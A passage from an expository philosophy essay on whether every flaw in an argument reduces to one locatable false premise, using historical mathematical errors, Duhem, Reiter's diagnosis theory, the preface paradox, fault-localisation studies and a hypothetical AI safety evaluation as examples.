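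Publishing a counterexample did not settle the matter either. Lhuilier had also described the picture frame, but the geometer Louis Poinsot still did not know of it 45 years later. In 1890 Ernest de Jonquières wrote that Cauchy's proof should have ended all indecision in 1811, and he dismissed the nested cubes as two polyhedra rather than one. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*, saving a theorem by redefining its terms to exclude the counterexample. The safety team could do the same by insisting that its policy was never meant to cover long conversations.

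Euler noticed that something was wrong with one of his proofs and abandoned it. Lhuilier later repaired it with what he called a "trifling observation". Evidently, someone can know that their proof needs a repair and still miss one that looks trivial.

Lakatos draws a similar conclusion about checking in general. The philosopher W. V. Quine had written that a mathematician finds a proof by insight and luck, but that others can check it afterwards. Lakatos replies that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof takes as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and may take decades or even centuries. So Lakatos, who made the best mathematical case for the reduction, also held something very close to the search reply.

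### Cauchy's theorem on continuous functions

Lakatos applied the same method to a theorem from Cauchy's 1821 textbook. A function is continuous if a small enough change in x makes only a small change in its value, so its graph has no jumps. An infinite series of functions converges if, at each x, the sum of the first n terms approaches a limit as n grows. Cauchy claimed that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous.

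In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception:

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

Every term is continuous and the series converges everywhere. Between −π and π its sum is x/2, so just below π the sum is close to π/2. At π every term is zero, so the sum is zero. The terms repeat every 2π, so just above π the sum is close to −π/2. The graph is a sawtooth that drops by π at every odd multiple of π.

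Cauchy's argument splits the series into the sum of its first n terms and a remainder. When x changes slightly, the sum of the first n terms changes only slightly, because each term is continuous. Because the series converges, the remainder is small both before and after the change if n is large enough. The whole sum therefore changes only slightly, so it is continuous.

Each sentence of this argument seems correct, but the number of terms that is "large enough" can differ from point to point. In Abel's series, keeping the remainder below 0.1 takes about 100 terms at a distance of 0.1 from π, and about 1,000 terms at a distance of 0.01. No number of terms is enough for every point. However large n is, the first n terms at the point 1/n below π add up to about 0.95, while the full sum there is about 1.57, so the remainder is still about 0.62.

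The missing condition is *uniform convergence*. A series converges uniformly on an interval if, for every ε > 0, there is an N such that for every n ≥ N the remainder after n terms is smaller than ε at every x in the interval. The same N must work for every x, whereas in ordinary convergence N can depend on x. With this condition, the proof succeeds. We can choose n so that the remainder is below ε/3 everywhere in the interval, and then make the change in x so small that the sum of the first n terms changes by less than ε/3. The full sum then changes by less than ε, because its change is at most the change in the finite sum plus the remainders at the two points.

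Philipp Seidel gave this diagnosis in 1847. It came 21 years after Abel's counterexample and 26 years after the theorem.

According to Lakatos, as Currie summarises him, the delay arose because Abel did not look for the error in the proof. Abel instead recommended restricting theorems of this kind to functions that can be written as power series, which are sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on. This ruled out the exceptions, but also many functions for which the theorem is true. Seidel searched Cauchy's proof for an assumption that Abel's series would violate, and so found a condition that he could add to the theorem.

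Seidel wrote that once one knows the theorem is not always true, and that its proof must therefore rest on a hidden assumption, the assumption is not very difficult to discover. This is good evidence for the reduction as practical advice. It suggests that the discovery took so long partly because mathematicians did not look in the proof, and believing that a hidden lemma must exist gives them a reason to look there. But Seidel was judging the difficulty after he had succeeded. He also needed to distinguish two kinds of convergence that Cauchy's argument had treated as one, and reading Cauchy more carefully would not have supplied the second kind. Others were coming to the idea by different routes. Karl Weierstrass had used uniform convergence in an 1841 manuscript that remained unpublished for decades, and George Stokes described a closely related condition at about the same time as Seidel.

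Historians disagree about whether Cauchy made this mistake. He often reasoned with infinitely small quantities, and in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson, who had given such quantities a rigorous theory, showed that the theorem is true if the series must also converge at points infinitely close to ordinary ones. Abel's series fails this stricter test, because at a distance 1/n below π, where n is infinitely large, the remainder after n terms is still about 0.62. Lakatos later favoured a similar reading. Other historians object that it attributes a twentieth-century theory to Cauchy, and they disagree about whether his 1853 restatement of the theorem corrected it or only clarified it. If the infinitesimal reading is right, the proof had no hidden lemma, and later readers took "convergent" in a weaker sense than Cauchy intended.

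Critics have also objected more generally to Lakatos's use of history. He called his dialogue a "rationally reconstructed" history and joked that actual history is often a caricature of such reconstructions. Some readers took this as permission for philosophers to invent the past. Currie doubts that Lakatos meant it that way, but thinks he relied too much on his rules' agreement with historical events and should have argued more for the rules themselves. The claim that the hidden-lemma rule would have saved mathematicians twenty years depends on this history, though the rule's logic does not.

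### A refutation that did not locate the error

A more recent theorem was in doubt for about fifteen years. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a paper on Alexander Grothendieck's proposal that algebraic structures called ∞-groupoids could describe *homotopy types*. Two spaces have the same homotopy type if one can be deformed into the other without tearing. An ∞-groupoid records the points of a space, the paths between points, the paths between those paths, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed to prove a precise version of Grothendieck's idea using *strict* groupoids, in which the rules for combining paths hold exactly.

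In October 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson released a paper, *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, that contradicted their main result. He argued that no strict groupoid can represent the surface of an ordinary sphere, even if one considers only the sphere's structure up to dimension three. Some two-dimensional paths in a strict groupoid can be combined in two different ways, and the exact rules force both ways to give the same result in either order. This makes a certain operation on the paths always give zero, but for the sphere it gives something other than zero. In a looser structure, the order would matter and a further path could record how, so the information about the sphere would survive.

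Simpson's argument covers every method of turning strict groupoids into spaces that preserves the homotopy groups, a basic kind of algebraic information. Kapranov and Voevodsky had stated two propositions implying that their method did so. Simpson therefore concluded that if those two propositions are true, then their result that strict groupoids can represent all such spaces is false. He did not say which step of their proof had failed, so in Lakatos's terms he had found a global counterexample without establishing whether it was also local.

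Voevodsky (2014) recalls in *Univalent Foundations*, a set of lecture slides, that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and had convinced each other that it did not apply to their paper. Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper.

Kapranov and Voevodsky had some reason to think that objections of this kind did not apply to their result. Simpson wrote that mathematicians had known in principle for some time that strict groupoids could not represent every homotopy type. But one of the earlier results applied only to groupoids in which every path has an exact inverse, and Kapranov and Voevodsky allowed looser inverses. Another applied only to the standard way of turning groupoids into spaces, and they had built their own. Simpson wrote the argument so that it covered their case too.

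Voevodsky gives two reasons why the situation lasted so long. The first is that Simpson could not show where the mistake was, so it was unclear whether the error was in the original proof or in the counterexample. In 2005, *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* still reported Simpson as concluding that one of the two papers must contain an error. The second is that Kapranov and Voevodsky were well regarded by 1998. Other researchers doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but nobody confronted the two men about it.

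The first of these reasons supports trying to trace flaws to particular steps. Two arguments contradicted each other, and a reader who could not follow both in detail had no way to choose between them. If Simpson had been able to quote a false step from the original paper, readers would have known which argument to reject. Locating an error can therefore establish that it exists, as well as explain it. But the reduction could not identify the false step. It implies only that if Simpson was right, some step in the other proof was wrong, which everyone involved already knew.

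The location of the error is still uncertain. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications*, an annotated list of Voevodsky's work, says that the main theorem is false and that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4". If so, the faulty passage was visible to readers from the beginning.

### A false lemma that nobody noticed

Voevodsky made another mistake that was local from the start. His paper "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", written in 1992–93, became part of the foundation of motivic cohomology, a theory used to study shapes defined by polynomial equations, but one of its key lemmas was false. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky discovered it only in 1999–2000, when he gave a series of lectures on the subject while Pierre Deligne took notes and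 checked every step. He found that the proof of the lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as he had stated it.

The lemma had a number and a precise statement, so anyone could have quoted it. The Institute for Advanced Study identifies it as Lemma 4.22 in the preprint and 4.23 in the version published in a book in 2000. Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument came out in 2006. Because the theory survived, applying the paper's results would not necessarily have exposed the mistake, and readers had to examine the proof itself.

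Voevodsky thought this was no accident. He believed that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. If he was right, the case is weaker evidence that the error was hard to recognise, because the seminar groups may have been able to see it but not checked the proof closely, having no reason to suspect it. A reviewer with limited time can still miss such an error, because they have to choose which of many plausible statements to check closely, and being false does not make a statement stand out.

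Some local errors are found sooner. Spencer Bloch published an influential paper in the same field in 1986, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, but repairing it was much harder. The new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of difficult argument, became public only in 1993, and took many more years to be accepted. Voevodsky's paper had grown out of an approach designed to avoid relying on Bloch's lemma, so he was working in a field where mathematicians already had reason to distrust short, plausible proofs.

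Quanta Magazine's *Will Computers Redefine the Roots of Math?* (2015) reports that Voevodsky feared such mistakes would accumulate, because a flaw in one proof affects every proof that relies on it. He turned to software that checks every step of a formal proof, so no one has to guess which steps need attention.

Abel noticed an exception to Cauchy's theorem after five years, Simpson published his objection to Kapranov and Voevodsky after about seven, and the false lemma in "Cohomological Theory" went unnoticed for six or seven. By this rough measure, the local error was found no faster than the other two. However, locating the fault in Cauchy's proof took another 21 years, and the fault in the Kapranov–Voevodsky proof still has only a probable location. Voevodsky had no such delay with the false lemma, because he found it by checking the step where it was. Three cases cannot establish a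 general rule, and all of them are errors that somebody eventually caught.

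## Must there be exactly one false premise?

A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, but it can have several. Voevodsky's false lemma was one faulty statement in a long paper, whereas the picture frame without diagonal joints is a counterexample to two steps of Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula. The claim that global flaws reduce to a single false premise therefore needs a separate argument that there is only one.

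In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, first published in 1904–5, the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why a failed prediction does not show how many premises are false. A physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also relies on other theories, including theories of how the instruments work. If together these imply a result that does not occur, the physicist learns that there is "at least one error" among them, but not where it is.

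Duhem's example is an experiment by Otto Wiener. Franz Neumann had held that the vibration in polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, two interfering beams should produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's claim by assuming that intensity depends on potential energy instead. Duhem thought that physicists were like a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

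The choice of what to blame has limits. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's point does not imply that people can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. W. V. Quine later made the broader claim that a scientist could give up even beliefs in mathematics and logic, and Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, treats the two theses separately. Duhem's narrower thesis is enough to raise a problem for the report on the 1,000 prompts.

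Suppose the team releases the model and finds that 6 percent of its answers in use are harmful. The prompts may have been too easy, the graders may have missed harmful answers, or people may have begun to use the model differently after its release. All three may have happened. If each made the test rate too low by a factor of 2.3, a true rate of about 6 percent would have looked like 0.5 percent. With only one of these distortions, the true rate would have been 1.15 percent, which is under the 2 percent limit. So if a reviewer found the problem with the prompts and the team corrected only that, the new test rate would be 1.15 percent, and the team would still release an unsafe model.

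### Conflict sets and diagnoses

In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1987) worked out exactly which combinations of faults could explain a failure. His theory starts with a list of a system's components, a description of how they behave when they work, and an observation that contradicts the assumption that they all work. A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the description and the observation. A *diagnosis* is a set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction if all the others worked. Dropping any component from a diagnosis would bring the contradiction back.

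A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is *minimal* if no smaller subset of it does. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. The theory also applies to arguments if we treat each premise as a component that works when it is true.

For the safety report, suppose everyone accepts the figure of 6 percent in use. It conflicts with three assumptions taken together:

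- A: the prompts resembled real use at the time of the test.
- B: the graders marked the answers correctly.
- C: use did not change after release.

The first conflict set is therefore {A, B, C}. The team then asks an outside panel to mark 200 of the stored test answers again. The graders had marked 1 of these as harmful, but the panel marks 12. D is the assumption that the panel marked correctly. B and D cannot both be true, so {B, D} is a second conflict set.

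Every diagnosis must include B or D, because of the second conflict. B is also in the first conflict, so {B} is a diagnosis. A diagnosis without B must include D, and because D is not in the first conflict, it must also include A or C. This gives {A, D} and {C, D}. The set {A, B} also hits both conflicts, but it is not minimal because B alone hits both.

So either the graders were wrong, or the panel was wrong and something else was too. Reiter's main example, a circuit that adds three binary digits, has the same pattern. Both digits of its answer are wrong. One logic gate feeds the calculation of both digits, so its failure alone could explain both errors. Otherwise, each wrong digit must have its own fault.

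A single fault can explain all the observations only if it belongs to every conflict set. If the second conflict had been between D and some fifth assumption, the two sets would have shared no premise, and at least two premises would have had to be false. Reducing the flaws to a single false premise therefore requires that all the conflict sets share a premise, and a reviewer cannot assume in advance that they do.

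Engineers have reason to prefer single faults because they normally expect components to fail independently. If A, B, C and D each had an independent 1 percent chance of being false, {B} would be about 50 times as likely as the two double faults combined. This reasoning is weaker for a report, because its premises often share an author. For example, a team in a hurry may write narrow prompts and give its graders poor instructions. A minimal diagnosis also lists only the faults that the evidence requires. If B is false, A could be false too, but the diagnosis would omit A until another observation exposed it.

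Further evidence can also increase the number of faults an explanation needs. Another device in Reiter's paper has three multipliers and two adders. The first adder adds the results of the first and second multipliers, and the second adder adds those of the second and third. Each multiplier should give 6, so both adders should give 12, but the first gives 10. A fault in either the first multiplier or the first adder could explain this alone. The second multiplier could also be giving 4, but then the third multiplier or the second adder must be faulty too, because the second adder still gives 12.

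Now suppose an engineer measures the second multiplier's output and gets 5. That rules out all four explanations, because the single-fault ones predicted 6 and the double-fault ones predicted 4. The second multiplier must be faulty. Given its output of 5, the first adder should have produced 11 instead of 10, so either that adder or the first multiplier is also faulty. The second adder should have produced 11 instead of 12, so either it or the third multiplier is faulty too. Before the measurement, either of two single faults could have explained the failure, but now the explanation needs at least three. An engineer who had already replaced the first adder would have fixed at most one of them.

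Computing the diagnoses is a separate problem from defining them. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that the algorithm in Reiter's paper could miss some diagnoses, and they published a revised version and proved it correct.

### Long texts and the preface paradox

The number of premises matters too. Suppose a report has 100 independent premises, each 99 percent likely to be true. The chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance that exactly one is false is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, which is also about 37 percent. The chance that two or more are false is the remaining 26 percent or so. So when the report contains a false premise, it contains only one about 58 percent of the time.

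| Premises, each 99 percent likely | Chance that at least one is false | Chance that only one is false, if any are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 96 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 58 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 16 percent |

A reviewer who finds one false premise in a short argument has probably found the only one, but a long report with one false premise probably has others, even if its authors are very reliable.

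These figures change if the premises depend on each other. Suppose the 100 premises come in 20 groups of five, and each group relies on one dataset, so its premises are all true or all false. The chance that all 100 are true rises to about 82 percent, but if any premise is false, at least five are. A defender of the reduction could fairly say that the report then has one mistake, a bad dataset, that produced five false sentences. The unstated premise "this dataset is accurate" would explain more than any of the five. A reviewer who quotes only one of those sentences has found a local error, but the authors may correct that sentence and leave the dataset alone.

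*The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), by the philosopher David Makinson, describes an author who believes every statement in a new book. The author has received corrections to earlier books, and so writes in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is wrong.

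Makinson tentatively answers that the example shows that each belief is rational, but not that the whole set is. He notes the unwelcome consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some of them. This is hard to do because the author does not know which statement to give up. With 100 independent statements that are each 99 percent likely to be true, it would be as unreasonable to abandon any particular one as to be sure of them all.

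The preface is a case of finding a flaw without locating it. Past experience gives the author good grounds to think that something in the book is wrong, but no grounds to suspect one page more than another. A reviewer of a long safety report can be in the same position, and neither has any reason to think that exactly one line is false.

### Faults of omission

Counting is even harder when the fault lies in something left out. Reiter's theory requires a list, fixed in advance, of the components that might fail. He acknowledges that it therefore cannot handle bridge faults in digital circuits, which are accidental connections between two wires. The absence of such connections is not a component, so it is not on the list. It resembles a hidden assumption, because the circuit diagram is correct only if there are no such connections, but the diagram does not show this.

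Software engineers have had to decide which part of a program to blame in such cases. *Fault localisation* is the task of identifying the code responsible for a failure, and its tools usually produce a ranked list of existing functions or lines. This is awkward if a programmer forgot to write some code, such as a check for an empty list.

Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, measured how common this is in two standard collections of real bugs. The reference fix only adds lines for 20.0 percent of the 500 Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 28.8 percent of the 854 Java bugs in Defects4J. At least one part of the fix is a pure addition for 52.4 percent of the Python tasks and 63.6 percent of the Java bugs. The 28.8 percent figure is close to an older estimate for Defects4J in the survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), which put faults of omitted code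 at 30 percent.

For missing code, the usual convention is to point to a neighbouring line. Earlier studies counted the line after the gap as the correct answer, and *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) also counts the line before it. These lines are a useful place for a programmer to start, but there may be nothing wrong with them. Quoting them would not show the flaw, as the definition of a local error requires. The programmer still has to work out what should go between them.

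There also isn't always one right place to make a repair. Shi and colleagues looked at cases in which the same model had fixed the same bug at least twice, with different guidance. The successful fixes changed different lines in 39.3 percent of these cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7 percent on Defects4J. In about one case in ten, they changed different files. Some of these differences may be trivial, and two fixes can both pass the tests without being equally good. But if a change in either of two places would fix the failure, the question of which one contains *the* error may have no answer.

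Researchers who score these tools face a similar choice when a fault has several locations. Like Xiao and colleagues' study of faulty lines, *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gives one score for naming every location and another for naming at least one. A reviewer who expects a single false premise is in effect satisfied with finding any one of the false premises.

Locating a flaw is also less useful without explaining it. Shi and colleagues removed clues about location from the SWE-bench Verified bug reports and asked a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to fix the bugs. It fixed 68.4 percent without help, 73.0 percent when told which functions or other code elements to change, 75.4 percent when given only a description of the cause, and 81.4 percent when given both. Adding the cause did not help on a set of 221 larger bugs, most of which required changes to several files. The model fixed 53.8 percent of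 these with the locations and 52.9 percent with both, a difference of two bugs. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, and they derived both kinds of help from fixes people had already written.

Omissions are also hard to detect in ordinary text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. They scored answers from 0 to 100, penalizing both missed items and wrongly named ones. On poems, three models scored between about 30 and 74. The same three scored close to 100 when the researchers inserted foreign lines instead. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7 percent on average. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison is still instructive. Unlike these models, a reviewer looking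 for a hidden assumption has no complete version to compare the argument with.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a newer study of models that check clinical notes, found a related pattern. A panel re-examined the problems that the models had reported and upheld 32.2 percent of the reports of a wrong dose and 24.6 percent of those of fabrication, but only 6.1 percent of those of omissions. Part of this gap may come from disagreement about what a note should include, because a missing detail counts as an omission only against some standard of completeness, while a dose is wrong whatever the reader expects. The paper points out that placeholders cannot help, because anyone who knew where to put one would already have the answer. An automated search for better instructions instead led to having the model check that each item on a list was present, which works for omissions that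 somebody has put on the list.

A missing statement is not always a fault either. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that models accepted 78 to 99 percent of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. The largest model flagged 4.7 percent of the deletions, compared with 29.3 percent of invented facts. But the question was whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer a deleted step from the rest of the solution. The models may have been right to accept many of these solutions, just as a reader is right to accept "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married".

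A defender of the reduction can turn any omission into a false statement by adding the premise that the text leaves out nothing important. For the safety report, this premise would be "the prompts cover every kind of use that matters", which is false. But the prompts leave out long conversations, other languages, pasted documents and rephrased requests, so someone could count either one false premise about coverage or four in the same report.

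### Joining premises with "and"

The defender can reply to all these cases by joining all the premises with "and" into one statement, which is false because at least one of its parts is. An argument with 100 premises then becomes an argument with one, and "exactly one false premise" is true of every valid argument with a false conclusion.

The reply is logically correct, but the joined premise lacks most of what made a false premise useful. One hundred statements can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and learning that their conjunction is false rules out only the one in which all are true. Suppose, as before, that the premises are independent and each is 99 percent likely to be true. A reviewer who knows that the conjunction is false, and who can get a truthful answer to any yes-or-no question, would still need at least 11 questions on average to identify all the false premises. Like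 the associated conditional, the joined premise can be constructed for every argument.

Joining the premises into one conjunction also hides how many need correcting. If the authors correct one false premise out of the 100, there is about a 42 percent chance that another remains, which would leave the conjunction false. With separate premises, the authors can at least record which ones they have checked.

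Refuting the conjunction also doesn't necessarily contradict the author, since the author in the preface paradox already denies that every statement in the book is true while still believing each one. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concludes that joining uncertain conclusions with "and" is unreliable, and considers keeping it only as a "lossy" rule. Each added statement can lower the probability of the whole, as with the 100 premises above. A critic who shows that the conjunction of 100 statements is false therefore confirms what a candid author expected, without giving the author a reason to change any particular page.

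An objection to a smaller conjunction of premises is more useful. For example, "Either the prompts were too easy or the graders missed harmful answers" leaves the team with two things to check.

Some premises about a combination are informative in a way that a conjunction is not. Suppose the team's policy tolerates any distortion that makes the test rate too low by a factor of less than three. The prompts, the graders and the change in users each make it too low by a factor of 2.3, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would pass all three. The false premise is that together they make the rate too low by a factor of less than four, which is what it would take to keep the true rate below 2 percent. The reviewer would find this error only by multiplying the three factors, which gives about 12. This single premise is the best description of the flaw, although it concerns all three parts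 of the test.

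## Can a choice of problem be false?

A choice of problem is a decision, so it can't be true or false, but people usually base it on claims that can be. For example, someone might propose building a bridge because people need to cross there, and a survey of local travellers could refute that claim. The reduction covers problem choice only if every bad choice is based on a false claim of this kind. Several philosophers have argued that some inquiries rest on something that is neither true nor false.

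### Assumptions without a truth value

R. G. Collingwood argued in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that every statement answers a question, and that every question rests on a presupposition without which it would not arise. Sitting on the deck of a ship, he saw a line stretched above him and thought it was a clothes line. His thought answered the question of what the line was for, and that question presupposed that someone had put the line there for a purpose.

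Collingwood called a presupposition *relative* if it is also the answer to another question. Someone who measures a field with a tape presupposes that the tape is accurate, but they can also ask whether it is and check it against another tape. An *absolute* presupposition is never the answer to a question. A pathologist looking for the cause of a symptom takes for granted that everything that happens has a cause, and Collingwood expected him to lose his temper if someone asked how he knew. Collingwood concluded that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false. He thought philosophers should record which ones people have made. He claimed that Newton's followers presupposed that some events have causes, Kant's that all do, and the physicists of his own day that none do.

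In the report on the 1,000 prompts, the assumption that the prompts resemble real use is a relative presupposition, since the team could investigate it. The assumption that harm comes in single answers, which graders can mark one at a time, is a better candidate for an absolute presupposition. The whole test depends on it, and nobody on the team treats it as an open question. But a reviewer could ask whether a conversation might do harm even though each answer in it is harmless, and could look for such conversations. Collingwood would probably reply that an assumption was never absolute if someone can investigate it. That reply would protect his thesis, but a reviewer then couldn't tell in advance which assumptions are beyond refutation.

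Collingwood's own history describes people giving up absolute presuppositions, which he explained by "strains" among the presuppositions they held at the same time. If he was right, people can have a reason to abandon a framing that nobody has shown to be false, and the reduction does not cover flaws of that kind.

Rudolf Carnap's "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" (1950) makes a similar distinction but leaves more room for the reduction. Carnap used *framework* to mean a way of speaking that comes with rules for settling questions. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an *internal* question, which the rules of arithmetic settle (101 is one). "Do numbers really exist?" is an *external* question, which people ask about the framework as a whole. Carnap thought external questions are really about whether to adopt the framework. Adopting it may be more or less useful for a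 given purpose, but it is not an assertion, so it can't be true or false.

However, Carnap added that facts can influence the decision, and that how efficient or fruitful a framework would be is a factual question. This concession largely supports the reduction. The safety team's decision to measure safety as the percentage of harmful answers has no truth value, but a reviewer can refute the claim that this percentage will show how much harm users come to. The only part the reviewer cannot refute is the team's judgment about how much weight to give a simple measure compared with a more precise one.

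P. F. Strawson raised a problem about the conclusion of an argument in "On Referring" (1950), where he considered someone saying that the king of France is wise at a time when France has no king. Bertrand Russell had held that this statement is false because it includes the claim that France has a king. Strawson thought that the question of whether it is true or false does not arise. In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), he said that one statement presupposes another if the first can be true or false only when the second is true. For example, "All John's children are asleep" presupposes that John has children.

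The usual proof of the reduction starts from a false conclusion, so it seems to fail when the conclusion is neither true nor false. Suppose the team reports that the bug behind the harmful answers is in the filter, when there are actually three separate bugs. Russell would call the report false and Strawson would say it is neither. But the proof needs only a small repair: if the conclusion of a valid argument isn't true, at least one premise isn't true either. A reviewer can also write down the presupposition, "there is exactly one bug behind the harmful answers", and this is plainly false. Strawson's theory therefore changes the name of the fault, from a false premise to a false presupposition, but a reviewer can still quote it. (Asking which premise of an argument is *the* false one has the same kind of presupposition.)

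Strawson later softened his view. In "Identifying Reference and Truth-Values" (1964), he allowed that we may well call it false to say that the king of France visited an exhibition yesterday, because the claim is about the exhibition and its visitors. Of the three philosophers, only Collingwood describes assumptions that a reviewer could never refute, and he doesn't say how to recognise them beforehand.

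### Three claims behind a choice of problem

Statisticians call solving the wrong problem an error of the third kind. An error of the first kind is rejecting a true hypothesis, and an error of the second kind is failing to reject a false one. In "Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting" (1957), A. W. Kimball added the error of giving the right answer to the wrong problem, and largely blamed poor communication between statisticians and their clients. Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham took up the idea in "On Systemic Problem Solving and the Error of the Third Kind" (1974), defining the error as the probability of having solved the wrong problem when one should have solved the right one.

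That probability is much harder to calculate than the other two. The safety team can work out how often a model with a 2 percent harm rate on prompts of this kind would give five or fewer harmful answers in 1,000. But it can't use the same data to work out the chance that these were the wrong prompts to use. To estimate that, the team would need a list of the problems it might have worked on and a way to decide which was right.

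"Wrong problem" can also mean several things. Someone who chooses a problem as a means to a goal normally relies on three claims:

- *Usefulness*: solving this problem would serve the goal.
- *Priority*: no available problem would serve the goal better.
- *Value*: the goal is worth serving.

A story that operations researchers often tell shows that the usefulness claim can be true when the priority claim is false. Tenants of an office building complain that the lifts are slow, and engineers work out the cost of faster ones. The manager instead puts mirrors beside the lift doors, people look at themselves while they wait, and the complaints stop. If the goal was to stop the complaints, faster lifts would have helped, so the usefulness claim was true. The priority claim was false because mirrors were far cheaper. Someone could still reject the value claim and say that the goal should have been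 to get people to work on time, which the mirrors don't help with.

The reduction works best for usefulness. The bridge where nobody needs to cross is not useful, and neither is the safety team's project if 6 percent of answers in use are harmful both before and after training. The premise "Lowering the rate on these prompts will lower the rate in use" would then be false. The reviewer still has to estimate what would have happened without the training, because use might have become riskier in the meantime, but this is an ordinary causal question.

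Priority is harder to assess. Suppose the team has one month, and that training on short prompts would reduce the harm rate in use from 6 percent to 5 percent, while training on long conversations would reduce it to 2.5 percent. Training on short prompts would be useful, but it would be the wrong priority. A reviewer can refute the claim that a project is the top priority by finding one better alternative, but confirming it would require comparing the project with every available problem, and nobody has a complete list of those.

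Taken literally, the priority claim is false for almost every project, because a better problem nearly always exists. A reviewer who raised this objection to every project would usually be right but would help nobody. A more reasonable version is that no problem the team could have been expected to consider would serve the goal much better for the same effort. Two reviewers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about this, because "expected" and "much" have no exact meaning. The team could make the claim precise by naming ten alternatives and saying that none would reduce the harm rate by more than one extra point. But the claim could then be true even if the list left out the best alternative.

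Philosophers disagree about whether value claims can be true or false. A. J. Ayer held in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that moral judgements express feelings and are neither true nor false. Moral realists think some are true regardless of what anyone feels. If Ayer was right, a well-argued plan for a worthless goal might contain no false premise, in which case its flaw would not reduce to one. On the realist view, the plan does contain a false premise, but quoting it is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares the goal.

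Many disputes about value are disputes about usefulness. A team might want a low harm rate because it expects fewer people to get hurt, and a reviewer can check that expectation. The team may also give a reason for wanting fewer people to get hurt, but eventually it will reach a goal it doesn't justify by any other. Such a goal has much the same role as one of Collingwood's absolute presuppositions.

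Mathematicians face these questions when they decide what to work on. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who was famous for them. In the past Bloom has criticised using these problems to measure AI progress, partly because they vary so much in difficulty and importance. He picked 68 of the 652 that were still open as a test for AI systems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom 2026), and he calls his choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets, a topic that both he and Erdős particularly liked.

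Yet Bloom also required that a solution to any of the problems, if a person had produced it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Judging that a problem meets this standard is partly a matter of taste and partly a prediction that could be false. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that some of the problems may have surprisingly simple solutions.

### What a proof assistant leaves unchecked

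Mathematics is an unusually good place to test whether a choice of problem can be false, because a computer can rule out nearly every other kind of mistake. Lean is one of the most widely used *proof assistants*, the kind of software Voevodsky turned to. Its *kernel*, the core program that checks each formal proof, accepts one only if every step follows the rules.

In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of checking. *Kernel verification* determines whether a proof establishes its formal statement, while *semantic review* determines whether that statement preserves the intended mathematics. A translation can compile and have a correct proof even though its meaning differs from the original.

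The precautions in *FrontierMath Erdős* show how far the first kind of checking can go. A model works on its proof in one isolated computer environment and submits it to another, where a program called Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted copy, that nobody has redefined any term it uses, and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox.

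These programs may have bugs, and people have found and fixed one in Lean that allowed false proofs. But the same software checks every theorem, so developers don't need to test it separately for each one. They do need to check each time whether the remaining premise is true, that the formal statement expresses what its author meant. This premise is a usefulness claim, because the goal is to answer the mathematician's question, and a proof of a different statement may not do that.

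### Erdős Problem 728

This premise was in doubt when an AI system tackled Erdős Problem 728. The problem is about factorials, where n! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. It comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors and asks about whole numbers a, b and n for which

a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

The question is how large the gap a + b − n can be. The problem on Bloom's website was to determine whether there are numbers a, b and n for which a and b are larger than εn and the gap is larger than C log n, where ε is a positive number, C is any positive number, and log is the natural logarithm.

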